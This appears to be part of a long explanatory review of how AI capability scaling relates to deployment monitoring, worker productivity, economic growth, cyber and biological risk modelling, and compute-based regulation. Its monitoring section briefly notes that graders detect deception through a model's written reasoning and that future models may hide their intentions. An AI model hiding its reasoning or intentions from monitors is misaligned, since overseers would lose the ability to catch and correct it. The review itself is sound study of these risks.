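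Once a model is in use, developers can replace assumptions about queries with real data. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million simulated ones but would occur about 100 times in a billion real ones. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and refitting the line as queries arrive. If the worst of the first 100,000 queries had a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer instead of the forecast 1.7%, the developer would know that the risk was growing faster than expected, possibly before any such answer had appeared.

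Monitoring can also reveal changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. A single forecast made before release would still soon be out of date.

A developer can count only the failures that its graders recognise. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations and the real failure rate is 1 in a million, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure. Graders can also miss deception. They often detect it by reading the model's written reasoning, but Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. Williams and colleagues also excluded business customers, temporary chats and traffic from other companies' software, so their rates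 may not apply to those uses.

Monitoring cannot undo a failure that has already happened. This matters little for a mislabelled calculation, but a great deal if a single answer could help someone cause a disaster. Correlated failures leave less time to respond, because the first case a developer notices may be one of hundreds already under way.

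## Do better models raise output in proportion, for workers and for the economy?

Better models usually help people get more done, but not in proportion to the models' progress. In the experiments and company records so far, the gain is also smaller for finished products than for single tasks. Estimates of the ten-year effect on the whole economy range from under 1% to about 20%, and part of that range comes from using the wrong quantity in a formula.

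### Translators with stronger and weaker models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, the Yale economist Ali Merali (2024) looked for a scaling law relating a model's training compute to its users' productivity. Merali randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 language models or to no AI. They translated short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Three other professionals graded each translation on a seven-point scale, and translators earned a bonus for a grade of 6 or more. The main measure was earnings per minute, which rises with both speed and quality.

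Access to any model cut the average time per text from 601 to 414 seconds. Among translators with AI, a tenfold increase in the model's training compute reduced the time per text by 12.3% and raised grades by 0.25 points and earnings per minute by 16.1%. Because the models were assigned at random, the stronger models probably caused these gains. But models trained with more compute also tend to be newer, so compute may not be the only reason they were better.

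The size of the effect is uncertain, since the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 29% for the gain in earnings. The 12.3% reduction in time comes from fitting a straight line to the times in seconds. When Merali fitted the logarithm of time instead, which corresponds to a power law, the reduction was about 9% per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, halving the time would take about 18 million times as much compute. Compute varied only a little over a hundredfold across the 13 models, so the power law may not hold anywhere near that far.

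Each tenfold increase in compute saved slower translators 21.1% of their time and faster ones 4.9%, with the two groups split at the median time taken on a first text without AI. A firm with highly skilled staff could therefore gain much less than average from a better model.

### Consultants, analysts and managers

A year later, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), which has the same main title as the earlier paper, extended the method to over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included writing reports, interpreting statistical tests, and making slides or project charts. Each participant again had one of 13 models or no AI. They earned $15 for acceptable work and $30 for a grade of 5 or more out of 7.

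Merali's main result is that each year of model progress reduced the time per task by 8%. He counted the months from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to each model's release, and gave people without AI a value of zero months. This mixes the benefit of better models with the benefit of having a model at all. If every model saved people the same 15% of their time, the fitted line would still slope downwards, because the people without AI would all be at month zero with the longest times.

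Merali's regression on compute avoids this problem because it includes only the 316 results from people with AI. Ten times the compute reduced the time by about 6%, with a 95% interval from a 16% reduction to a 6% increase. The p-value was about 0.31, which means that if compute made no difference, almost a third of such experiments would still produce a slope at least this far from zero.

He also attributes 56% of the yearly progress to compute and 44% to better algorithms. He estimated that growth in compute saved 4.8% of the time per year, subtracted this from the total of 8.3%, and treated the remaining 3.5% as algorithmic progress. But he took the total from the regression that includes people without AI and the compute effect from the one that excludes them, so any fixed benefit of having AI would be counted as algorithmic progress.

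On tasks that needed no outside tools, time fell by 10.7% per year of model progress. On tasks that needed them, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the reduction was 4.8% and not statistically significant. Participants could use the models only through a text chat with limited access to tools, which Merali acknowledges may understate what AI can do on such tasks. For this reason, the result is a poor guide to current agents, which can operate the tools themselves.

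He also reports that AI raised basic earnings per minute by 81.3%, from $0.69 to $1.24, which matters for the economic estimate below. The $0.69 is the constant of a regression that adjusts for profession and task, so it describes one reference group rather than the average person without AI. Without the adjustment, earnings rose from $0.98 to $1.47, a 50% increase.

Even the 50% overstates the time saved by a typical participant. Average time fell by only 101 seconds out of 1,600, or 6%, which was not statistically significant. Earnings per minute can rise much more because very quick completions raise the average disproportionately. For example, two people who each take 20 minutes over a $15 task each earn $0.75 per minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 35, the average time is the same, but their average earnings are $1.71 per minute.

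### Better models, the same quality of work

Expert graders also marked 109 answers that 11 of the models wrote on their own, for the tasks without tools. The average grade rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they used.

The weakest models scored between 3.3 and 3.7 alone, so people who used them improved on the models' work. The strongest scored between 5 and 6, but people who used them handed in worse work than the model could have written alone.

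The contrast is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The slope for people with AI was −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute (95% interval −0.33 to 0.27), which differs from the models' own slope by about 2.5 standard errors. The result also shows the problem with the yearly trend. When Merali counted people without AI as month zero, grades on the same tasks appeared to rise by 0.38 points per year of model progress, but they did not rise with compute among people who all had a model.

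Merali suggests that people settle for work that seems good enough, and that they cannot improve an answer far above their own level. Pay may have contributed, since a grade of 7 earned no more than a 5. But the average grade was below 5, so many participants missed a bonus that the strongest models' own answers would usually have earned. Some may have used the model for only part of the task. Participants rated their use of it at 3.59 out of 5 on average.

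The translators' grades did improve with compute, so quality does not hit a fixed ceiling in every task. Translators may recognise a good translation more easily than consultants recognise good advice. A firm that gave such work to the models would still need someone who could tell a good answer from a bad one, because compute explained only 9% of the variation in the grades of the models' answers.

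### How far do programmers' gains travel?

Software development leaves a record from the first line of code to the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used these records in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* to study more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They examined three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work without supervision. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

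Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding the first kind of agent brought the increase to about 140%, and adding the second kind brought it to 180%. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations at each stage.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
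| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to weak links, the human steps that AI doesn't speed up. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. The higher this number, the more easily extra units of one input can make up for a lack of the other. At zero, the inputs must come in fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies.

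To see what 0.25 means, let X be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it, and give them equal weight. The standard formula for output is then

Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent is −3 because (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If X and H both start at 1, Y is 1. Doubling the code raises Y to 1.21, and unlimited code raises it only to 1.26. Doubling both code and human effort would double Y. The equal weights are for illustration, but with any weights, more code alone can raise Y only up to a limit.

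These estimates are observational, and people may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two tools without AI, a paid GitHub subscription and the packaging software Docker. After developers adopted them, commits rose by 14% and 23% respectively. These increases are small compared with the effect of agents, but large enough to account for part of the effect of autocomplete. The estimate for releases also covers far fewer people than the one for commits, because it includes only developers who had released something shortly before adopting the tool. Of the 17,346 people who adopted the agent Claude Code, only 2,800 qualified. The decline in the table may therefore partly reflect differences between these groups.

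A release has little value if nobody uses it. Demirer and colleagues also tracked new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in two and more mildly in a third. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't rise in any marketplace, and a growing share of new apps found almost no audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data also leave out software that companies build for themselves, which could provide much of the benefit.

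### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers some of that internal work, using records of 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, when the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, compared with 21.2 in early 2025.

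AI did not cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. In their main estimate, AI had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains after adoption of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows as developers use AI more. They also regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company encouraged AI use and set no limit on spending.

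The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But human reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68% and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly but doesn't rule out problems that take longer to appear. He and colleagues could not measure the value of the additional code.

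Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold.

The two studies disagree about whether better models caused these gains. Demirer and colleagues found that the increase in commits among early adopters of Claude Code grew sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and they attribute most of that growth to the model. In the other study, He and colleagues could not separate the effect of new models from that of growing use. When they tested an invented release date in August 2025, a month with no new model, the apparent effect was as large as for the real releases. A jump in output after a release is therefore weak evidence that the model caused it unless researchers can rule out other changes around the same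 date.

Randomised trials could help, but they are getting harder to run. In a trial with data from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI. When METR (2026) tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who expect to benefit most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so METR believes its new data underestimate how much AI speeds up work and considers them unreliable.

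### From tasks to the whole economy

To estimate the effect on the economy, Merali used a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper first circulated in 2024, calculates the gain in GDP from the share of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on those tasks. With two further factors, the formula is

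gain = share of tasks × labour's share of costs × cost saving × share of cases where AI is profitable.

According to Merali, Acemoglu's values are 19.9%, 57%, 27% and 23%. Their product is 0.7% over ten years.

Merali kept the first two values. For the third, he started with his estimate that AI makes people 1.813 times as productive and assumed that the time per task would keep falling by 8% a year. He used the fifth year to represent the whole decade, which gives

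1.813/0.92⁵ − 1 = 1.751,

a productivity gain of 175.1%. He left out the last factor, and got 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 19.9%.

However, the formula uses a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who produces 2.751 times as much per hour needs 1/2.751, or 36.4%, of the time for each task. The saving is therefore 63.6%, and the gain is 0.199 × 0.636 × 0.57 = 7.2%. For small improvements, the saving is close to the increase in output per hour. For example, 1% more output per hour saves 0.99% of the time.

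The table repeats the calculation for other years. Apart from the 19.9%, its results are recalculations that do not appear in Merali's paper.

| Point in time | Output per hour, compared with no AI | Gain if one enters the productivity gain | Gain if one enters the cost saving | Cost saving, with the 23% factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.81 times | 9.2% | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| After 5 years | 2.75 times | 19.9% | 7.2% | 1.7% |
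| After 10 years | 4.17 times | 36.0% | 8.6% | 2.0% |
| If the tasks cost nothing | Unlimited | Unlimited | 11.3% | 2.6% |

With the cost saving, a further five years of progress adds only 1.4 points, because AI has already removed most of the cost. If AI's current benefit is about 50% rather than Merali's 81.3%, the figure after five years falls from 7.2% to 6.4%. The result is therefore not very sensitive to his scaling law and depends far more on the share of tasks, which the formula keeps fixed.

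Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, so the corrected figure is also an approximation. For larger ones, it matters how readily people shift their spending towards tasks that have become cheaper. If s is the affected share of costs, A is the rise in output per hour and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, a standard model gives

gain = [s·A^(σ−1) + 1 − s]^(1/(σ−1)) − 1.

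Here s is 0.199 × 0.57 = 0.113 and A is 2.751. With σ = 0.25, the value that Demirer and colleagues found within software development, the gain is 8.7%. If σ is close to 1, it is about 12%. With σ = 2, it is 19.9%, exactly Merali's figure. His estimate could therefore be right if tasks across the economy replace one another easily, but he doesn't make that assumption, and the evidence from software points the other way. (Substitution between the stages of one production process may well be harder than between different goods and services.)

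In the paper on translators, Merali gives a good argument for dropping the 23% factor. The factor comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm may have to buy cameras and other equipment. In his own experiment, running the models for all the translators cost less than a dollar in total. Heavy use of agents costs far more, as the spending at He and colleagues' company shows, although $856 a month is still small compared with an engineer's salary. Firms also have to pay for training, checking and reorganisation, so the right factor is probably above 23% but below 100%.

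Other critics think Acemoglu's method leaves out the most important effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he dismisses AI's effect on research in a single sentence. It suggests that AI could double the growth rate of productivity just by letting more scientific fields advance through computing power. Merali also leaves research out of his estimate and says the true gain could be much higher for that reason. If AI speeds up research, productivity could keep growing faster for many years, whereas the savings in the table raise output only once.

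### Fast growth or slow diffusion?

Growth models can let the share of tasks that AI affects change instead of assuming it is fixed. In Epoch AI's GATE, for example, investment pays for compute, more compute lets AI automate a larger share of tasks, and the additional output pays for further investment.

A much simpler calculation shows why the share matters so much. Suppose every product requires all tasks in fixed proportions, AI does a share f of them at no cost, and the workers who did them move to the remaining tasks. Each remaining task then has 1/(1 − f) times as many workers, and output rises by the same factor. Automating 20% of tasks raises output 1.25 times, automating 50% doubles it, and automating 90% raises it tenfold. Weak links limit the gains at first, but output can grow very rapidly once few of them are left. The calculation exaggerates the speed of the change because real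 workers can't switch jobs so freely and need buildings and machines.

To forecast growth from compute, such a model needs a curve that relates compute to the share of tasks AI can do. None of the experiments above measured that curve. Merali's participants worked on nine tasks he chose in advance, and both software studies cover a field in which AI is unusually advanced.

The AI Futures Project relates AI companies' revenue to a capability index instead of looking at individual tasks. Revenue is easier to observe than productivity, and it shows that customers expect some benefit. But it doesn't measure how much they produce with AI. At He and colleagues' company, spending on one tool rose about twelve times as much as the number of pull requests. A forecaster who used that spending to measure output would have greatly overestimated the gain.

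The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between improving AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Even a sudden leap in methods would not change the economy suddenly, because the other two steps would still take time. Firms have to discover what works in their own business, often relying on knowledge nobody has written down, and they have to be cautious where mistakes are dangerous.

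Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool the company Epic developed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often means the doctor has recognised the infection. They make a similar point about benchmarks. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of the law, which language models recall well, more than the practical skills lawyers need.

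Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing the number of users with the amount of use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study behind these figures estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that workers were about a quarter more productive while using AI. Use has grown since 2024, at least in software, where more than 70% of developers in a 2026 survey cited by He et al. said they used AI every day. Rapid adoption in one field is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they expect the effects to arrive at different times in different sectors.

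Their main historical parallel is electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The large gains came when owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. A study by He and colleagues found something similar on a much smaller scale. In code collections the company had started since 2022, developers' output rose by 44% after they adopted AI, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer collections also used more modern programming tools, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. But if old systems do hold back the gains, firms will have to rebuild them to get the full benefit, and how fast they do so will depend on budgets and staff as well as on better models.

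## Can capability scores be turned into estimates of harm to society?

Nobody has fitted a scaling law to harm from AI. There is no record of that harm comparable to the official output figures that economists use to check growth forecasts. Researchers also have only one society to study and can't rerun it with more or less capable AI, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues could fit a scaling law for loss because they trained over 400 models and measured each one.

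Serious events are also rare, so a change in their rate is hard to detect. Suppose a certain kind of disaster happens once a decade on average, and AI doubles that rate. The next decade would then bring two on average, but even at the old rate there is a 26% chance of two or more. By the time the doubling became clear, developers would have replaced the models many times.

Defenders repair weaknesses and attackers change tactics, so the same model may do more damage in one year than in the next. As more attackers adopt AI, researchers also have fewer attacks carried out without it to use for comparison.

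### From benchmark scores to yearly losses

Researchers instead break harm down into quantities that they can estimate separately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to do this. It favours numbers because a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase attacks is hard to prove wrong. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The project was led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. For each kind of attack,

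expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In a hypothetical example, 100 groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. Suppose AI then increases the number of groups by 20%, the success rate from 2% to 3%, and the damage per success by 10%. Because these increases multiply, the expected harm nearly doubles to $19.8 million a year, even though no single factor doubles.

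Every step of an attack must work, so the chance of success is the product of the steps' success rates. For an attack with six steps, raising each step's success rate from 80% to 90% raises the overall chance of success from 26% to 53%.

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to connect these quantities to AI capability. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked nine cybersecurity experts questions such as how likely an attacker is to succeed at a given step when using an AI system that can solve every task up to a particular one. The experts gave estimates with upper and lower limits, discussed them, and revised them. The team then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and multiplied them to get a distribution of yearly losses.

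Expert judgement therefore takes the place of the fitted curve in a scaling law. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked it.

The human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, which took 50 estimates from each of them. To cover all nine scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. In the scenario both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in total harm than the simulated ones did, in some cases more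 than ten times as large.

According to the simulated experts, the AI systems of October 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing. However, neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so that estimate relies on scores for a different skill. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that experts can see precisely where they disagree.

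### How does the uncertainty add up?

Suppose each of the four factors could be three times too high or three times too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the typical error of a sum of four independent terms is √4 times that of one term, so the uncertainty of the product is

√4 × ln 3 = 2 ln 3 = ln 9.

The estimate of total harm is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 9 in either direction. In the example above, the $10 million estimate becomes a range from $1.1 million to $90 million.

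However, the errors may well be correlated, because someone who underestimates how much AI helps with one step will probably underestimate how much it helps with the others. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ on the logarithmic scale, the factor becomes 3 to the power 2√(1 + 3ρ).

| Correlation between errors | Uncertainty of the product, either way | Range around $10 million |
|---|---|---|
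| 0 | 9 times | $1.1 million to $90 million |
| 0.2 | 16 times | $0.6 million to $160 million |
| 0.5 | 32 times | $0.3 million to $320 million |
| 1 | 81 times | $0.1 million to $810 million |

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such methods. It notes that most current risk models treat factors as independent and that this is rarely justified. For example, a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Murray and colleagues partly account for correlated errors by taking all the values in each simulated run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's high estimates are used together.

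Wider uncertainty also raises the expected harm, because a few very large values pull the mean above the median. Suppose harm follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% chance of falling within a factor of 9 of the median in either direction. The mean is then about 1.9 times the median. If the factor is 81, the mean is about 12 times the median.

This helps explain why AI appeared to reduce expected harm in two of the nine scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts argued that current tools would hinder skilled attackers more than help them. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the mean even if a typical attack is just as damaging.

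Comparisons between estimates of harm can be more reliable than the estimates themselves. If the assumed number of attackers is three times too high both with and without AI, dividing one estimate of total harm by the other cancels the error. Two risk models might also give different figures for yearly damage but identify the same defence as the one that would prevent the most harm.

### Attack scenarios or a wider network?

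*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper that shares some authors with the workshop report, proposes another approach. It uses a Bayesian network to estimate the chance that a threat crosses a set limit, which could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. The network is a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to those it affects, and each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it.

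An invented network with two inputs shows how this works. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a new model is strong at hacking and, independently, a 50% chance that defences are good. The chance of crossing the limit is as follows:

| | Good defences | Poor defences |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 10% | 40% |
| Weak model | 2% | 10% |

Weighting the four cases by their probabilities gives an overall chance of 17%. New evidence about one variable changes this estimate. If a test shows that the model is strong, the chance rises to 25%, and if defenders also improve their systems, it falls to 10%.

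Murray and colleagues also represent their scenarios as Bayesian networks, so the two approaches differ mainly in what they include. The SaferAI models follow particular attacks step by step and estimate the damage in dollars. This shows which step a defender should make harder, but the models omit attacks outside the nine scenarios, so the total is probably too low. The wider network includes defences explicitly and is more useful for decisions about thresholds, but it has less detail about how an attack unfolds.

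Adding detail to a network quickly increases the number of probabilities it needs. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others of the same kind needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, probabilities, and experts would have to guess most of them. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other. The scenarios have a similar weakness because each assumes a fixed level of defence.

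The workshop participants expected to need several models, as weather forecasters do, and thought disagreement between the models would help show which assumptions matter. Forecasters can check their models against the weather every day, but there are no past AI catastrophes to check a model against, and the models are meant to help prevent future ones. Until there is a better test, researchers can at least check individual links in the chain by experiment.

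### Does AI help novices in a biology laboratory?

The best evidence on one such link comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

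The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. With only nine successes in total, the first row is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps.

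The trial was designed for much higher success rates. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence against a very large effect, but not against a moderate one.

The result still contrasts with models' performance on written tests. Hong and colleagues chose these models partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks, and leading models outperform experts on some of those tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices got about 5% of computer-based problems right without AI and over 17% with it. Using that ratio, about 3.4, as the uplift in a risk model would have exceeded the top of the range for a typical laboratory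 task.

Several things may explain the gap. Models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, and a novice may not recognise such mistakes. Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more access alone might not have helped.

The trial can't show what later models would do, because they may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues also say their result is not an estimate of the worst case. They tested novices, and trained biologists may benefit more because they can judge the answers. And they supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial doesn't measure how hard those are to obtain.

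The trial's method can still be used, and repeating it with the same tasks could show whether uplift has grown, though a new trial would need more people or more time to detect a moderate effect. It would also reduce the uncertainty in only one part of the chain. The original trial's estimate for a typical task is uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction. Using this in place of one of the four threefold uncertainties in the earlier calculation lowers the total uncertainty from a factor of 9 to about 7.5. Even knowing that quantity exactly would lower the total only to 6.7.

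### Why do laws use training compute?

Legislators have mostly avoided these difficulties by using training compute, which is easier to measure. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and places additional duties on its developer. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above this threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall below it.

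The compute threshold is based on the assumption that danger increases with training compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend it as a first filter because compute is correlated with capability and risk, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can verify it. A regulator can therefore decide which models to examine more closely before anyone has tested them.

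*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a compute limit should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, because capability is already an imperfect proxy for risk and compute is one step further removed. Heim and Koessler agree that regulators should not choose safety measures based on compute alone. The two papers therefore disagree more about how much to trust a compute threshold than about its purpose.

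How well a compute threshold works depends on the harm. In the studies described earlier, hazardous biological knowledge rose closely with compute, while persuasiveness depended more on post-training, so a threshold would catch hazardous biological knowledge more reliably.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective as methods improve. If the compute needed for a certain ability halves every year, an ability that takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in two years. After that, developers can reach it without crossing the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch these models, but also many harmless ones. Heim and Koessler recommend updating the threshold and combining it with other measures.

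A limit on risk itself would be more direct. California's SB 53, for example, defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But a regulator needs a reliable estimate of expected harm to enforce a numerical limit on it. Suppose the limit were $100 million a year. If estimates could be 9 times too high or too low, a developer would need a central estimate below about $11 million to be confident of complying. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most advanced models should use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop report that the code doesn't define the term.

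### Whose harm does the number count?

Even a perfect forecast of total harm could be misleading if people disagree about what counts as harm. Diaz and Madaio (2023), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, raise this objection to scaling laws in general. Their argument has four steps:

1. A performance score depends on whose data the test contains.
2. As the test data grow, they tend to include more communities.
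3. Those communities can have incompatible ideas of what a good result is.
4. The risk that a single measure misrepresents some of them therefore grows with the data.

The third step goes beyond the familiar finding that a system works better for some groups than for others, because groups can also disagree about what counts as better. For example, people from different groups disagree about which messages are toxic, so a filter can improve by one group's standard and get worse by another's. If a speech recogniser makes more errors with one dialect, by contrast, everyone can still agree that errors are bad.

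Suppose a larger model raises satisfaction by 5 points in one community and lowers it by 20 in another. If the second community makes up 10% of users, average satisfaction rises by 2.5 points. At 20% the average doesn't change, and at 30% it falls by 2.5 points. A developer who fitted a scaling law to data from early users only could predict an improvement that disappears as the product spreads to more of the second community.

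Diaz and Madaio therefore propose adding a third axis to the usual graph of training data and performance. It could show the size of the test data, or the number of countries, languages or communities that use the system. They don't fit a scaling law with this third axis, but they cite a study of image datasets in which models trained on more data were more likely to label Black people's faces as criminal.

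The best reply is that the objection applies to what people conclude from a scaling law. The law itself can accurately predict loss on a given text even if loss is a poor measure of what users want. Researchers can also fit separate curves for different groups, as *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* does for regional varieties of English. A larger number of communities does not have to mean more conflict, since a model can give different users different answers.

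This reply works well when the groups share a standard, but less well when they don't. Separate curves can show that one community gains and another loses, but someone still has to decide how to weigh the gain against the loss. Diaz and Madaio suggest looking at the group that fares worst by its own standard, but warn that this could protect groups with toxic values.

Risk models also have to choose how to weigh losses to different victims. Murray and colleagues measure all harm in dollars so that they can compare different attacks. On that scale, a $50,000 loss to a large company counts 100 times as much as a $500 theft from someone who can't pay the rent. Reporting who bears the losses, as well as the total, would at least make this weighting visible.

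### Predicting harm or watching for it?

In May 2026, experts from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They called forecasting AI's effects on society a central goal of risk assessment that current research greatly neglects. They also considered such forecasting fundamentally difficult, because the effects are diffuse and depend on how AI interacts with existing institutions.

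Their recommendations rely more on observation than on a general formula. They recommend field tests that start small and expand gradually, as drug trials do, along with uplift studies, usage data and the structured risk analysis used in nuclear safety and aviation. They also treat society's ability to withstand failures and misuse as equal in importance to prevention, because recent incidents have shown that prevention alone is not enough.

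Watching for harm can give an early warning that capability scores can't. In one study, posts on a ChatGPT forum showed a sharp rise in talk of emotional dependence almost six months before journalists reported on it. But such data cover only people who use AI and write about it. An estimated 6.8 billion people don't use generative AI, and they can still lose a job to it or become targets of someone who uses it for fraud.
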